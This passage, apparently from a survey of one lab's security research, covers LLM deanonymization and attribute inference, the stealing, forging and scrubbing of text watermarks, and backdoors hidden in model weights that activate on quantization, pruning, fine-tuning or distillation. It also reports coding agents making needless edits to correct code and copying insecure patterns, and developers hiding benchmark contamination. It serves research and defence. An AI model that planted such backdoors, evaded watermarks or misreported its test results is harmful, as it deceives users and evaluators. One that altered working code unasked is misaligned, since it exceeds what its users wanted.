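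Models can also infer personal attributes from photographs with nobody in them. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, collected pictures from Reddit, mostly of rooms and objects, with 554 labels for personal attributes. In one example, a Green Bay Packers logo on a dormitory wall points to Wisconsin. The best of seven models, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, inferred 77.6 percent of the labels correctly. It refused 54.5 percent of plainly worded requests, but none once they were reworded. Labelling the pictures by hand took about 40 hours and cost about $1,400, while the model took five minutes and cost $12. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), by other researchers, combines clues from many of a person's images to infer attributes including health conditions and psychological traits.

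All these scores come from models that are now old. The most telling recent result is about identifying people, and it comes from a team that includes Tramèr and others at ETH, but not Vechev. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly abstained on the others, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Because the users' own links establish who they are, this result does not depend on a labeller's judgement.

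The result depends on who was in the sample. People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify. They also tried the agent on 33 scientists from a set of partly redacted interviews that Anthropic published. The agent appeared to identify nine of them, though the team had to judge the matches by hand.

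Wrong names would matter more in ordinary use. On Hacker News, the agent named the wrong person for about 7 percent of the accounts, and Lermen and colleagues expect the rate of false matches to be similar elsewhere. If only 100 of 1,000 accounts belonged to people the agent could find, then at the same rates it would name about 67 people correctly and 74 wrongly.

An attacker can demand more certainty and accept fewer matches. In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed pool of LinkedIn profiles and required 99 percent of the proposed matches to be right. Their method found 45.1 percent of the true matches, while an older method without language models found 0.1 percent. At the same threshold, their method found 2.8 percent of the true matches between Reddit users across film forums, where people reveal much less about themselves.

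## Attacks on watermarks and on published model weights

A company can watermark the text its language model writes so it can recognise the text later. People who download a model to run it themselves rely on tests of the published version. The lab found ways around both safeguards. Its first attack on published models reuses intervals, a tool from certification.

### The red-green watermark

By early 2024, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet had pledged to watermark their models' output. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) disputed some researchers' view that text watermarking schemes were ready for use.

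The most prominent watermarking schemes divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. At each step, a pseudorandom function uses the previous token and a secret key to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on the green list. The program then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens before picking the next token. This rarely changes the choice when the model is almost certain of the next token, but where several words would do, it makes a green one more likely, and the text still looks ordinary to anyone without the key.

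The owner of the key can rebuild the lists for any text, count the green tokens and compute

$$z = \frac{n_{\text{green}} - \gamma L}{\sqrt{L\,\gamma\,(1-\gamma)}},$$

where *L* is the number of tokens. Suppose γ is 0.25 and the text has 200 tokens. Without a watermark, it should contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6. If it contains 90, *z* is about 6.5, which chance would produce less than once in ten billion texts. A detector that tolerates one false alarm in 1,000 needs a *z* of about 3.1, or 69 green tokens. An editor who rewrites the text until only 65 are left therefore escapes detection.

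The green list can depend on more than one previous token. A longer context produces many more lists, so an outsider has more to learn before forging the watermark. But editing one word then changes the lists for several later tokens, which makes the watermark easier to remove. Researchers had concluded that designers must trade resistance to forgery against resistance to removal. A variant called SelfHash, which uses three previous tokens and the candidate token, seemed to offer the best compromise, and earlier researchers considered it safe from forgery.

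### Stealing the rules

Jovanović and colleagues assume an attacker who can send prompts to the watermarked model and read the replies, as any customer can. The attacker knows which scheme the company uses but not the key, has no access to the detector, and runs a separate open model.

This is enough because the watermarked text contains evidence of the watermark's rules. If a token follows a certain context three times as often in the company's replies as in ordinary text, it is probably on the green list for that context. With many replies, the attacker can build a rough copy of the lists. The attacker can then spoof the watermark by making an open model favour the presumed green tokens, so that its text passes for the company's. The attacker can also scrub the watermark from the company's real output by using a paraphrasing model that avoids those tokens.

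SelfHash is vulnerable to this attack even though most sequences of three tokens are too rare to learn from. It combines its tokens by taking the one with the smallest hash value (a number computed from the token), so a single token in the context often determines the list. What the attacker learns about that token applies to every context in which it has the smallest value. Without this shortcut, the average success rate of the forgeries fell from around 80 percent to below 50 percent.

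The attack used 30,000 replies, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. A forgery counted as a success only if GPT-4 judged it a decent answer to the prompt and a detector set to one false alarm in 1,000 flagged it as watermarked. Against the SelfHash watermark, 80 to 86 percent of one attacking model's forgeries succeeded across two sets of prompts. The rates were similar for answers to harmful requests, so an attacker could make it look as if a company's model had written abusive text. In the attacker's worst result across the five schemes studied, 54 percent of forgeries succeeded.

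The researchers tested scrubbing on long texts, averaging more than 1,000 tokens, because watermarks are harder to remove from them. A standard paraphrasing program removed the SelfHash watermark from at most 3 percent of the texts, but from 76 to 90 percent when it used the stolen rules. The best method without those rules, five rounds of paraphrasing, removed it from at most 32 percent. The supposed trade-off gives little protection, because a watermark is easier both to forge and to remove once its rules are stolen.

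The researchers tested the attack on two open Llama models to which they had added the watermarks themselves. They used ChatGPT's prices only to estimate the attack's cost. Jovanović and colleagues knew of no text watermark in commercial use at the time, so nobody could have exploited the attack yet. Using several secret keys at once, an obvious countermeasure, did not stop the forgeries.

### Hidden watermarks and traces of forgery

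The lab's *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) shows that it is also difficult for a company to keep its watermark secret. The paper presents statistical tests that use only ordinary queries, and they easily detected seven variants from the three most prominent families of watermark. Even schemes that preserve the model's overall probabilities were detectable. To test for a red-green scheme, a customer can vary an irrelevant word just before the model chooses between two equally suitable words. If the choice keeps changing with that word, a watermark is a likely cause.

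The lab also studied how to detect forged watermarks. A forger learns the watermark's rules from a limited number of replies, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) hypothesises that this leaves traces in the forged text. The forger should know the colours well after common word sequences but have to guess after rare ones, whereas the real watermark works equally well after both. The paper uses a hypothesis test that treats text as genuine unless the pattern of colours suggests otherwise. Such a test can make forgery harder without changing the watermark. It fails if the key leaks, because a forger with the key knows all the rules.

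In 2025 Gloaguen and colleagues designed a watermark for diffusion language models. An ordinary red-green scheme uses the previous token to colour the next one, but a diffusion model may not have generated the previous token yet. Their scheme averages over the tokens that might appear there. It also favours tokens that make their neighbours more likely to be green, and it uses the same detector as ordinary red-green schemes.

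### SynthID-Text and robustness in 2026

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google added to its Gemini chatbot in 2024, is the best-known text watermark in commercial use. It uses pseudorandom numbers to choose each token from several candidates, without changing the model's scores.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, tested it along with a red-green scheme and a third watermark. Their attack follows the lab's. The main change is that it chooses at each token which kind of evidence about the rules to use, instead of combining all the evidence in a fixed way. They gave both attacks 10,000 watermarked texts.

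The next table shows how well the SynthID-Text detector worked on text that Llama 3 8B wrote in response to writing prompts. The middle column gives the probability that the detector scores a watermarked text above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the share of watermarked texts it detects when set to flag 1 percent of unmarked texts.

| Treatment of the text | Ranked correctly | Caught |
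|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 18% |
| Paraphrase with the lab's 2024 attack | 0.62 | 5% |
| Paraphrase with the attack by Zhang and colleagues | 0.54 | 3% |

Most of the damage comes from plain paraphrasing, which needs no stolen rules. But paraphrasing alone almost never worked against SelfHash, although the texts in that experiment were very long.

SynthID-Text resisted forgery better than removal. In tests on a smaller model, genuine text had an average detector score of 0.584, while forgeries reached only 0.503 with the lab's attack and 0.505 with the newer one. The red-green scheme was easier to forge. On Llama 3 8B, 15 percent of forgeries from the lab's attack and 47 percent of those from the newer attack passed a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

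Fifteen percent is far below the 80 percent that Jovanović and colleagues reported, even though their detector was stricter. The two studies used different models and watermark settings. The smaller number of texts probably doesn't explain the gap, because Jovanović and colleagues had found that about 10,000 queries worked nearly as well as 30,000. The 80 percent figure is best read as what the attack can achieve against particular schemes, not as a general rate.

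Later researchers treat the lab's attack as a standard test. *MarkSec* (2026), which compares attacks on watermarks, calls the lab's attack JSV, after its authors' initials. *RLSpoofer* (2026) offers a lighter tool for measuring how easily someone can forge a given watermark.

Removal is a realistic threat because paraphrasing programs are free and a student or spammer has an obvious reason to use one. They could also use an open model with no watermark. Forgery takes more work and has a narrower purpose, which is to discredit a company or to frame a user if the watermark encodes an identity. It succeeds only if other people accept a watermark as proof of origin. In 2026, a watermark works well on text that nobody has tried to disguise, but it is weak evidence in a dispute where someone had a reason to tamper with the text.

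### One compressed model, many originals

A published model usually stores each weight with 16 or 32 bits. Quantization reduces this, often to 4 bits, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. With 4 bits, quantization rounds each weight to the nearest of only 16 possible levels.

Suppose that the largest weight in a block is 1 and the levels are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 then becomes 0.5, so an original weight of 0.3 and one of 0.7 are indistinguishable after compression. In general, if *s* is the size of the largest weight in the block and the levels before scaling are α<sub>1</sub>, α<sub>2</sub> and so on, then a weight *w* rounds to level *j* when

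$$s\,\frac{\alpha_{j-1}+\alpha_j}{2} \;<\; w \;<\; s\,\frac{\alpha_j+\alpha_{j+1}}{2}.$$

Each weight has one such interval. Together the intervals form a box with billions of dimensions, and every full-precision model inside it compresses to the same model.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, showed that full-precision models that compress to the same weights can behave very differently. An attacker with a malicious compressed model finds a well-behaved full-precision model that compresses to it, and publishes only the well-behaved one, perhaps on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The published model passes safety tests, but a user who compresses it unknowingly recreates the malicious one.

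The attacker wants every set of weights in a box to give the same compressed model, much as a researcher working on certification wants to prove that every input in a box gets the same label. The arithmetic of rounding guarantees that the compressed model will be the same, but Egashira and colleagues had to show by experiment that the box contains a well-behaved model.

In one experiment, which tested four kinds of security flaw in Python, an attacked version of StarCoder 3B, a model for writing code, avoided the flaws 82.6 percent of the time at full precision. The original model avoided them 70.5 percent of the time, so a cautious user might even have preferred the attacked version. After compression to 8 bits, its figure fell to 2.8 percent. In another experiment, an attacked version of Google's Gemma 2B mentioned McDonald's in 0.13 percent of its answers before compression and in up to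 74.7 percent afterwards. Scores on general benchmarks mostly changed little, so they would not have clearly revealed the attack. Safety training did not prevent it either, as it worked about as well on a small Microsoft model that had been through such training.

Some models are easier to attack than others. The largest weight in a block sets the scale *s*, so a few large weights widen the intervals for every other weight in the block. Microsoft's Phi-2 has more large weights than StarCoder 1B, and its intervals are almost twice as wide. The attack made the two versions of Phi-2 differ by up to 80 percentage points in code security, compared with 56 for StarCoder 1B.

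### GGUF files and pruning

These experiments used simple methods that round each weight separately once the scale is fixed. Many people instead use GGUF, the file format used by the programs llama.cpp and Ollama. Its most common variants adjust the scale to fit a whole block of weights, so changing one weight can affect how others in the block round. This makes exact intervals impractical to compute.

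Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used approximate intervals instead. Some weights then round differently than the attacker planned, but most round as planned, which was enough for the attack to work. They prepared one version of Llama 3.1 8B to produce insecure code in nine GGUF variants. At full precision, all its code passed the security test, compared with 71.5 percent for the original model. In the nine compressed versions, only 11 to 44 percent passed. The format's complexity did not prevent the attack. On two other complex formats, the method still made the code less secure, but it hardly ever made the model insert the word "McDonald's".

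Pruning also shrinks a model, by setting its least important weights to zero. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) attacked the three pruning methods in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. These methods largely agree on which weights matter least, and an attacker can predict which ones they will remove. The attacker puts the bad behaviour in weights that are likely to survive and suppresses it with weights that are likely to be removed, so the behaviour appears when the user prunes the model. In most cases, pruning removed more than 99 percent of the suppressing weights.

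One of their tests measured jailbreaking, here meaning how often the model complies with harmful requests it should refuse. Before pruning, the attacked Llama 3.1 8B complied with 2.0 percent of them, compared with 7.3 percent for the original model. After pruning, it complied with 19 to 93 percent, depending on the pruning method and how many weights were removed.

### Fine-tuning and distillation

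Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own data. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well until a user fine-tunes them, then behave badly even if the user's data are harmless. The attacker cannot know which data the user will choose, so they simulate fine-tuning on general data and rely on the effect carrying over to the user's data.

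The attack's effect varied with the fine-tuning data. An attacked Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 65.3 percent of its answers after fine-tuning on mathematics, but in only 0.6 percent after fine-tuning on general instructions, presumably because those data trained it to answer ordinary questions normally. In the jailbreaking tests, an attacked Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to between 56 and 95 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also raised the unmodified model's rate from 4 percent to between 11 and 43 percent, so the attack caused only part of the increase.

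Gloaguen and colleagues' measurements only partly support their claim that the attack is robust to the user's choices. With their standard settings, a small Llama model fine-tuned on medical questions inserted the word in 43.6 percent of its answers. The rate fell to 8.8 percent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights, and to below 5 percent with each of the three other learning rates they tried. An attacker who reaches thousands of users may be satisfied with a few successes, but any particular user has a good chance of never triggering the attack. The researchers tested no models with more than three billion weights.

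Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the output scores of a larger "teacher". In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) examined whether a student inherits the teacher's backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. In six teachers with known types of backdoor, the trigger produced harmful answers to 10 to 93 percent of harmful requests. In their students, the rate was below 6 percent. The usual triggers are rare words that hardly occur in distillation texts, so the student sees almost no examples of the backdoored behaviour.

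De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from several common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone shifts the teacher's scores slightly towards the bad behaviour, and the student learns these shifts from clean text. The full trigger worked on the student in up to about 60 percent of cases. Students of a clean teacher already gave harmful answers about 10 percent of the time, or 20 percent after distillation on mathematics, so the attack raised the rate by somewhat less than 60 percentage points. The attacker also has to guess what kind of data the user will choose, which is plausible because many people use the same few public datasets. The backdoor sometimes transferred even when the guess was wrong.

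### One model for many triggers

Each of these attacks depends on how the user handles the model. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this dependence by treating compression, pruning and merging (averaging the weights of two models) as different kinds of disturbance to the weights. The attacked model is meant to behave well when undisturbed and badly under any of these disturbances. The method replaces the intervals with rough random imitations of each disturbance.

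The researchers tested 156 combinations of four models, three kinds of bad behaviour and 13 ways of changing the weights. In 137 of them, the changed model misbehaved in at least 20 percent of cases, a low bar that many results far exceeded. The attack also worked on several compression methods it was not designed for, with success rates of 96 percent or more for five out of six. It is less stealthy on some models. In the jailbreaking test, the attacked Llama 3.1 8B kept only about 91 percent of the original's benchmark performance.

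The following table compares the lab's attacks that insert "McDonald's" or "McDonald" into answers. The models and test sets differ, so small differences in the rates mean little. The last two columns give the lowest and highest rates across the methods or datasets in each experiment.

| What the user does | Model | Before (%) | Lowest after (%) | Highest after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple quantization, 3 methods | Gemma 2B | 0.13 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
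| GGUF quantization, 9 variants | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 23.9 | 85.9 |
| Pruning, 7 settings | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 4.7 | 98.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 4 datasets | Phi-2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 65.3 |
| Any of 13 changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 5 | 100 |

An attacker can therefore expect a high rate in some cases, but cannot count on it for a particular user. Rates were uniformly high only for the simple quantization methods, which are also the only ones whose intervals the attacker knows exactly.

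### Defences

The simplest defence against the quantization attacks is to add random noise to the weights before compressing them. The attack depends on each weight staying within the range that rounds to the attacker's chosen value, and noise pushes many weights out of that range. In the 2024 experiments on Phi-2, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after compression from 18.5 to 97.5 percent. A tenth of that amount raised it to only 32.6 percent, while ten times as much cut the model's full-precision score on a programming test from 48.7 to 9.8 percent. The right amount differs between models, and users have no easy way to find it if they don't know whether a model has been attacked.

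Defences against pruning attacks had similar gaps. One pruning method uses sample texts to determine which weights to keep, and giving it examples of refusals reduced the jailbreak rate on Qwen2.5 7B from 86.7 to 3.7 percent, with some loss of general ability. With another method, the same examples reduced the rate only from 93.0 to 90.3 percent. A few steps of training on refusals after pruning also removed the jailbreak, but training on general data did not, so a user would have to know what to train against.

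By 2026 other groups were working on both attacks and defences. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) adopts the lab's threat model and strengthens the attack. In tests reported in *ReQOR* (Seo, Park and Park, 2026), this stronger attack inserted the chosen content into 76 percent of answers from a compressed Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 22 percent for the lab's 2024 method. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) proposes a defence that measures how compression shifts the weights and subtracts this shift. It also considers an attacker who knows about the defence and uses very large weights to make the rounding coarser. Seo and colleagues found the defence effective against three attacks, but it lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge by more than 11 points.

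Their own method, ReQOR, compares each part of the compressed model with the same part of the original on harmless text. Where the results differ most, it adds a small correction that restores the original's behaviour. This requires no knowledge of the attack. On Qwen2.5 3B, ReQOR reduced the success rate of the strongest jailbreak from 88 percent to 2.4 percent using about 3 percent more memory, and to zero with a larger correction. Older defences largely failed against a newer attack that plants a few huge weights so that many others round to zero, but ReQOR withstood it.

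ReQOR works because the full-precision original behaves well, which also makes the attack deceptive. To use ReQOR, a user therefore needs both the original and the compressed copy. Many GGUF users never have the original because they download a file that someone else has already compressed.

These defences are also the best argument for publishing the attacks. Zhan and colleagues, who released their code, argue that a determined attacker could already have done the same, and that publication gives defenders a stronger test. Seo and colleagues, for example, tested their defence against the lab's 2024 attack. But public code also helps people who could not have built such an attack themselves.

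### Model hosts and realistic threats

In 2024 Egashira and colleagues wrote that popular sharing sites such as Hugging Face had no thorough testing of compressed models. They recommended that the sites check whether a model still behaves well after quantization. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues were still urging people to test models in the form they will use, which suggests that such checks had not become routine.

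All the attacks on weights require the victim to download a model from an untrustworthy source. A user who compresses a model taken directly from Meta or Google is safe from them unless the company is malicious or an intruder has replaced the file. But many people use modified versions from strangers. In 2025 Hugging Face had more than 70,000 models in the GGUF variants that the lab attacked, and volunteers often do the compressing. A volunteer may check the original, find nothing wrong, and unknowingly pass on a malicious file.

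An attacker with an audience could also publish an openly malicious model and hope that nobody tests it. Hiding the behaviour is worth the trouble only when people test the full-precision version and trust the compressed one. Jailbreaking is a poor reason to do this, since anyone who wants a model without safeguards can already download one. Making the model write insecure code is a more plausible goal, because users may not notice the flaws and the attacker could exploit them later.

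Testing the compressed model would expose most of the behaviours in these experiments, since a model that mentions McDonald's in three quarters of its answers is hard to miss, but it might not expose a backdoor. In one test by Zhan and colleagues, compressing Llama 3.1 8B to a common 4-bit format activated a backdoor that made it answer in Chinese. The compressed model did so for 95 percent of prompts containing a certain three-word phrase and for none of the others. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong with the model before or after compression.

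## Evaluations of code security, test contamination, legal compliance and mathematics

The lab's quantization attack deliberately made models write insecure code, but models also do so without tampering. In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked QwQ 32B, an open model that reasons in text before answering, for a function that greets a website's users by name. The function worked, but it put the name into the page unchanged, so an attacker can choose a username containing code that the browser will run. When the researchers added a request for secure code, the model only trimmed the spaces around the name.

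The lab first tried to train models not to make such mistakes, but it needed better tests to find out whether the training had worked.

### Training models to write secure code

Jingxuan He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, which steers a model without changing its weights. SVEN supplies the model's layers with a short series of trained vectors, called a prefix, which the model treats as internal states it had already computed from earlier text. One such prefix pushes the model towards secure code, and another pushes it towards vulnerable code. The training data are pairs of programs from before and after a security fix. A fix usually changes only a few tokens, so the training concentrates on those. For a changed token *x* in the secure version, it lowers the loss

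$$-\ln \frac{P_{\text{sec}}(x)}{P_{\text{sec}}(x) + P_{\text{vul}}(x)},$$

where the two probabilities come from the model with the secure and the vulnerable prefix. If both prefixes give *x* the same probability, the loss is 0.69. If the secure prefix gives it 0.6 and the vulnerable one 0.2, the loss is 0.29. For the unchanged tokens, a penalty keeps the predictions close to those of the original model, to preserve its general programming ability.

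To score the results, He and Vechev had models complete programs in which a particular flaw was likely, then checked the output with CodeQL, a static analyser that searches code for known patterns of mistakes without running it. CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion weights, wrote secure code 59.1 percent of the time. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3 percent, and the vulnerable prefix lowered it to 36.8 percent.

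SafeCoder, which followed in 2024, is designed for models that take instructions in ordinary language. It mixes security fixes into general instruction training, making the tokens of each fix's secure code more likely and those of the vulnerable code less likely. It improved security by about 30 percentage points, with little change in the models' general usefulness.

Both results depend on the analyser. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoBaxBuilder* that static analysers miss real flaws and report false ones, and that their reliability varies between programming languages. The lab also measured security and correctness on separate tasks, so a program that didn't do what the user wanted, such as an empty function, could count as secure because it had no vulnerabilities.

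### Working exploits

*BaxBench* (2025), by Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and others, requires each program to pass both functional and security tests. The benchmark describes 28 back ends, the parts of web applications that run on the server and handle requests. A model has to write each one in 14 frameworks across six programming languages, for a total of 392 tasks. The finished program runs in an isolated environment, where functional tests send it ordinary requests and check the replies, and then prepared exploits attack it. One kind of exploit requests a file outside the permitted folder and succeeds if the reply contains a secret string that the testers planted there.

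Exploits, like other attacks, can prove a program insecure but not secure, so the published share of secure programs is an upper limit.

In the first results, OpenAI's o1 wrote a working back end for about 60 percent of the tasks, and the best model wrote code that was both correct and secure for 35 percent. On average, exploits broke about half of the working programs. By the end of 2025, in tests by von Arx and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote correct code for 81 percent of the tasks and code that was both correct and secure for 60 percent. Part of that rise may come from a change in scoring, since von Arx and colleagues left out attacks that exhaust a server's memory or processor. They did so because these attacks often exploited limits the task never specified.

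Von Arx and colleagues also automated the writing of such tests with AutoBaxBuilder, a pipeline in which a language model invents an application, writes functional tests for it and then writes exploits. The pipeline runs each exploit on two versions of a program, one with the flaw and one without, and accepts the exploit only if it succeeds on the flawed version and fails on the other. The model creates the version without the flaw from a description of the flaw, without seeing the exploit's code, so it cannot simply block that particular attack. A new application requires less than $4 and 15 minutes of human checking, compared with three hours to write one by hand.

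The researchers first ran the pipeline on BaxBench's 28 applications. The new functional tests produced the same result as the old ones on 80.9 percent of the programs. The disagreements led the researchers to two faulty tests and two ambiguous descriptions in BaxBench. The new exploits flagged more than twice as many programs as insecure. The researchers examined all 71 exploits by hand and found only one unsound. The experts who wrote the original exploits had evidently missed many vulnerabilities, so the early security scores were too high.

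The pipeline then produced a set of 40 new applications, called AutoBaxBench. The table gives the scores of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study. An endpoint is an address where the application accepts one kind of request.

| Test set | Applications | Average endpoints | Correct (%) | Correct and secure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 28 | 1.9 | 81 | 60 |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 10 | 1 | 81 | 36 |
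| AutoBaxBench, medium | 20 | 3 | 84 | 40 |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 10 | 5 | 83 | 25 |

Correctness barely changes from row to row, so the differences come almost entirely from security. Even the "easy" applications are much less secure than those in BaxBench, although they have fewer endpoints. Stricter exploits probably explain much of this. A result such as "60 percent of the code is secure" therefore depends on the exploits used to test the code as well as on the model.

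*SecPI* trains models to reason about security without being asked. The researchers filtered a public collection of programming exercises for tasks where a security flaw was possible, which left 1,327. A stronger model, DeepSeek R1, solved each task under a detailed instruction to list the likely flaws, write the code and revise it. The researchers then trained smaller models on R1's reasoning and code but left out the instruction, so that the models would not depend on it. Training a model with 32 billion weights cost less than $100.

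On CWEval, a benchmark of short functions, the share of QwQ 32B's solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 48.2 to 62.2 percent. On BaxBench, it rose from about 18 to 22 percent, after both versions of the model were given extra training on the benchmark's format. Across four models, the share of working BaxBench programs that were secure rose by 23.3 percentage points, but the share of all programs that were both correct and secure rose by only 2.3 points.

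These two measures can diverge because the secure share of working programs also rises when insecure programs stop working. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) gives an example from a rerun of BaxBench in one framework. Supplying the model with formal security requirements raised the secure share of working programs from 65 to 86 percent. But out of 28 programs, those that worked fell from 26 to 21, and those that were both correct and secure rose only from 17 to 18.

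Newer agents still do badly on harder tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) has 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, and some of the tasks require an agent to rebuild a whole source tree. The best of six frontier agents produced correct and secure code on 25 percent of the tasks.

### Agents in existing code

Most professional programming changes existing code in a repository, which holds all of a project's files. In 2026 the lab studied three things that coding agents come across in this work: instructions, outdated bug reports and security flaws in other people's code.

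The instructions are often in a file called AGENTS.md, which more than 60,000 public repositories contain. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known ones whose developers had written such files. An agent succeeded at a task if its change passed all the tests. Files generated by a language model lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the generated files raised costs by 20 percent or more.

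The agents did follow the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, and fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains the extra cost. Overviews of the repository, which agent developers recommend, did not help them find the relevant files sooner.

The study does not show that the files are useless, since a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected in 138 tasks. Many files also set style conventions that the tests do not check, so an agent could follow them perfectly without raising its score. In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani describes a separate experiment on 124 real code changes, in which an AGENTS.md file cut median running time by about 29 percent and output tokens by about 17 percent. Both results may be right, because users also pay for the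 text the agent reads, and a few very long runs barely affect a median.

Following the instruction file becomes a problem when it is out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), only about 4 percent of the agents' choices matched the existing code when the instructions contradicted it. Adding one sentence raised this to 91.4 percent. Without that sentence, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

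In a March 2026 blog post, the SRI Lab claimed that agents "fix" correct code more than half the time. The lab applied the correct fix to each of 235 tasks, then gave the agents the original bug report. The agents were supposed to leave the code alone, although they could change tests and documentation. No model left the code alone significantly more than half the time.

The later paper, *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), reports lower rates of needless edits than the blog post. It used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports, and found needless edits in 35 to 65 percent of cases. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 60.5 percent of cases, compared with 24 percent in the blog post. More than half of the blog post's tasks came from lesser-known projects, which may account for some of the difference. *Confident and Wrong*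 (2026), a separate study with 50 runs per model, found needless edits in 60 to 90 percent of runs. Needless edits are a real problem, but how often they occur depends heavily on the tasks and models.

The next table, from Gloaguen and colleagues' paper, shows how much the wording of the request matters. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which the agent left the code unchanged. This is correct in the first two columns of figures but a mistake in the last two, because a weaker model had already tried and failed to fix the bug.

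| Request | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, bug remains | GPT-5.4 mini, bug remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to solve this | 56.5 | 36.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 | – | – |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or make no change | 80.5 | 88.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

The last request helps because it presents doing nothing as a success. When asked only to reproduce the bug, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix almost as often but still made many more edits. The request that prevents needless edits also makes agents more likely to accept a failed repair. More reasoning time made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

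The abstention score counts every code change as a failure, even a harmless one. In nearly half of Sonnet 4.6's failed runs, the agent made an edit that did not meaningfully change what the program does. Such edits clutter a project, but the score doesn't measure how many of the other failed runs broke something.

Chenhao Sun, who had worked on dual randomized smoothing, is the first author of the third study, *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in the security of similar code elsewhere. In 96 back-end tasks, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of programs that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having no neighbours. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure results was 35.4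 percentage points lower when similar code was insecure than when it was secure.

The agents seem to copy specific patterns. When the neighbouring code had flaws that could not occur in the new task, the security of the agents' code hardly changed. When asked to explain an insecure choice, agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed other code in the project. They found the flaw 69.9 percent of the time when asked to review the same code for bugs, so they often had the knowledge to avoid it. Warnings in the prompt reduced the copying but did not stop it.

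The researchers chose places where a memory error had already occurred, so the 35-point gap is not an estimate for everyday programming. The comparison between secure and insecure surrounding code is still sound, because nothing else about the task changed.

### Contamination

Most of these benchmarks are public, so their questions can end up in a model's training data. The study of outdated bug reports avoids this problem because the right answer is to change nothing, so having memorised the correct repair doesn't help a model. For an ordinary benchmark, evaluators have to check whether a high score reflects ability or memorisation.

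In February 2024, Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Müller and colleagues showed in *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* that a dishonest developer can hide test contamination by rephrasing the test questions before training a model on them. The model's score still rises, but detectors that look for the original wording find little.

ConStat, which Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev published later that year, instead measures how contamination affects scores, and it doesn't need the training data. It compares a model's performance on a benchmark with its performance on a second set of questions that should test the same ability. These can be rephrased versions of the originals, new questions of the same type, or a different benchmark for the same skill. A model that has memorised only the original wording will do worse on the rephrased questions. One that has memorised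 the content may handle the rephrased questions but not the new ones.

A simple difference between the two scores would be misleading, because the second set may just be harder. ConStat therefore also tests a group of reference models and fits a curve *h* that predicts a model's benchmark score from its score on the second set. The estimated inflation is

$$\Delta = S_{\text{benchmark}} - h(S_{\text{second}}).$$

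Suppose that reference models that score 60 percent on the second set usually score 64 percent on the benchmark. If a suspect model scores 60 percent on the second set and 77 percent on the benchmark, its inflation is 13 points rather than 17, because the reference models also score four points higher on the benchmark. ConStat then repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data to check whether chance could have produced the gap.

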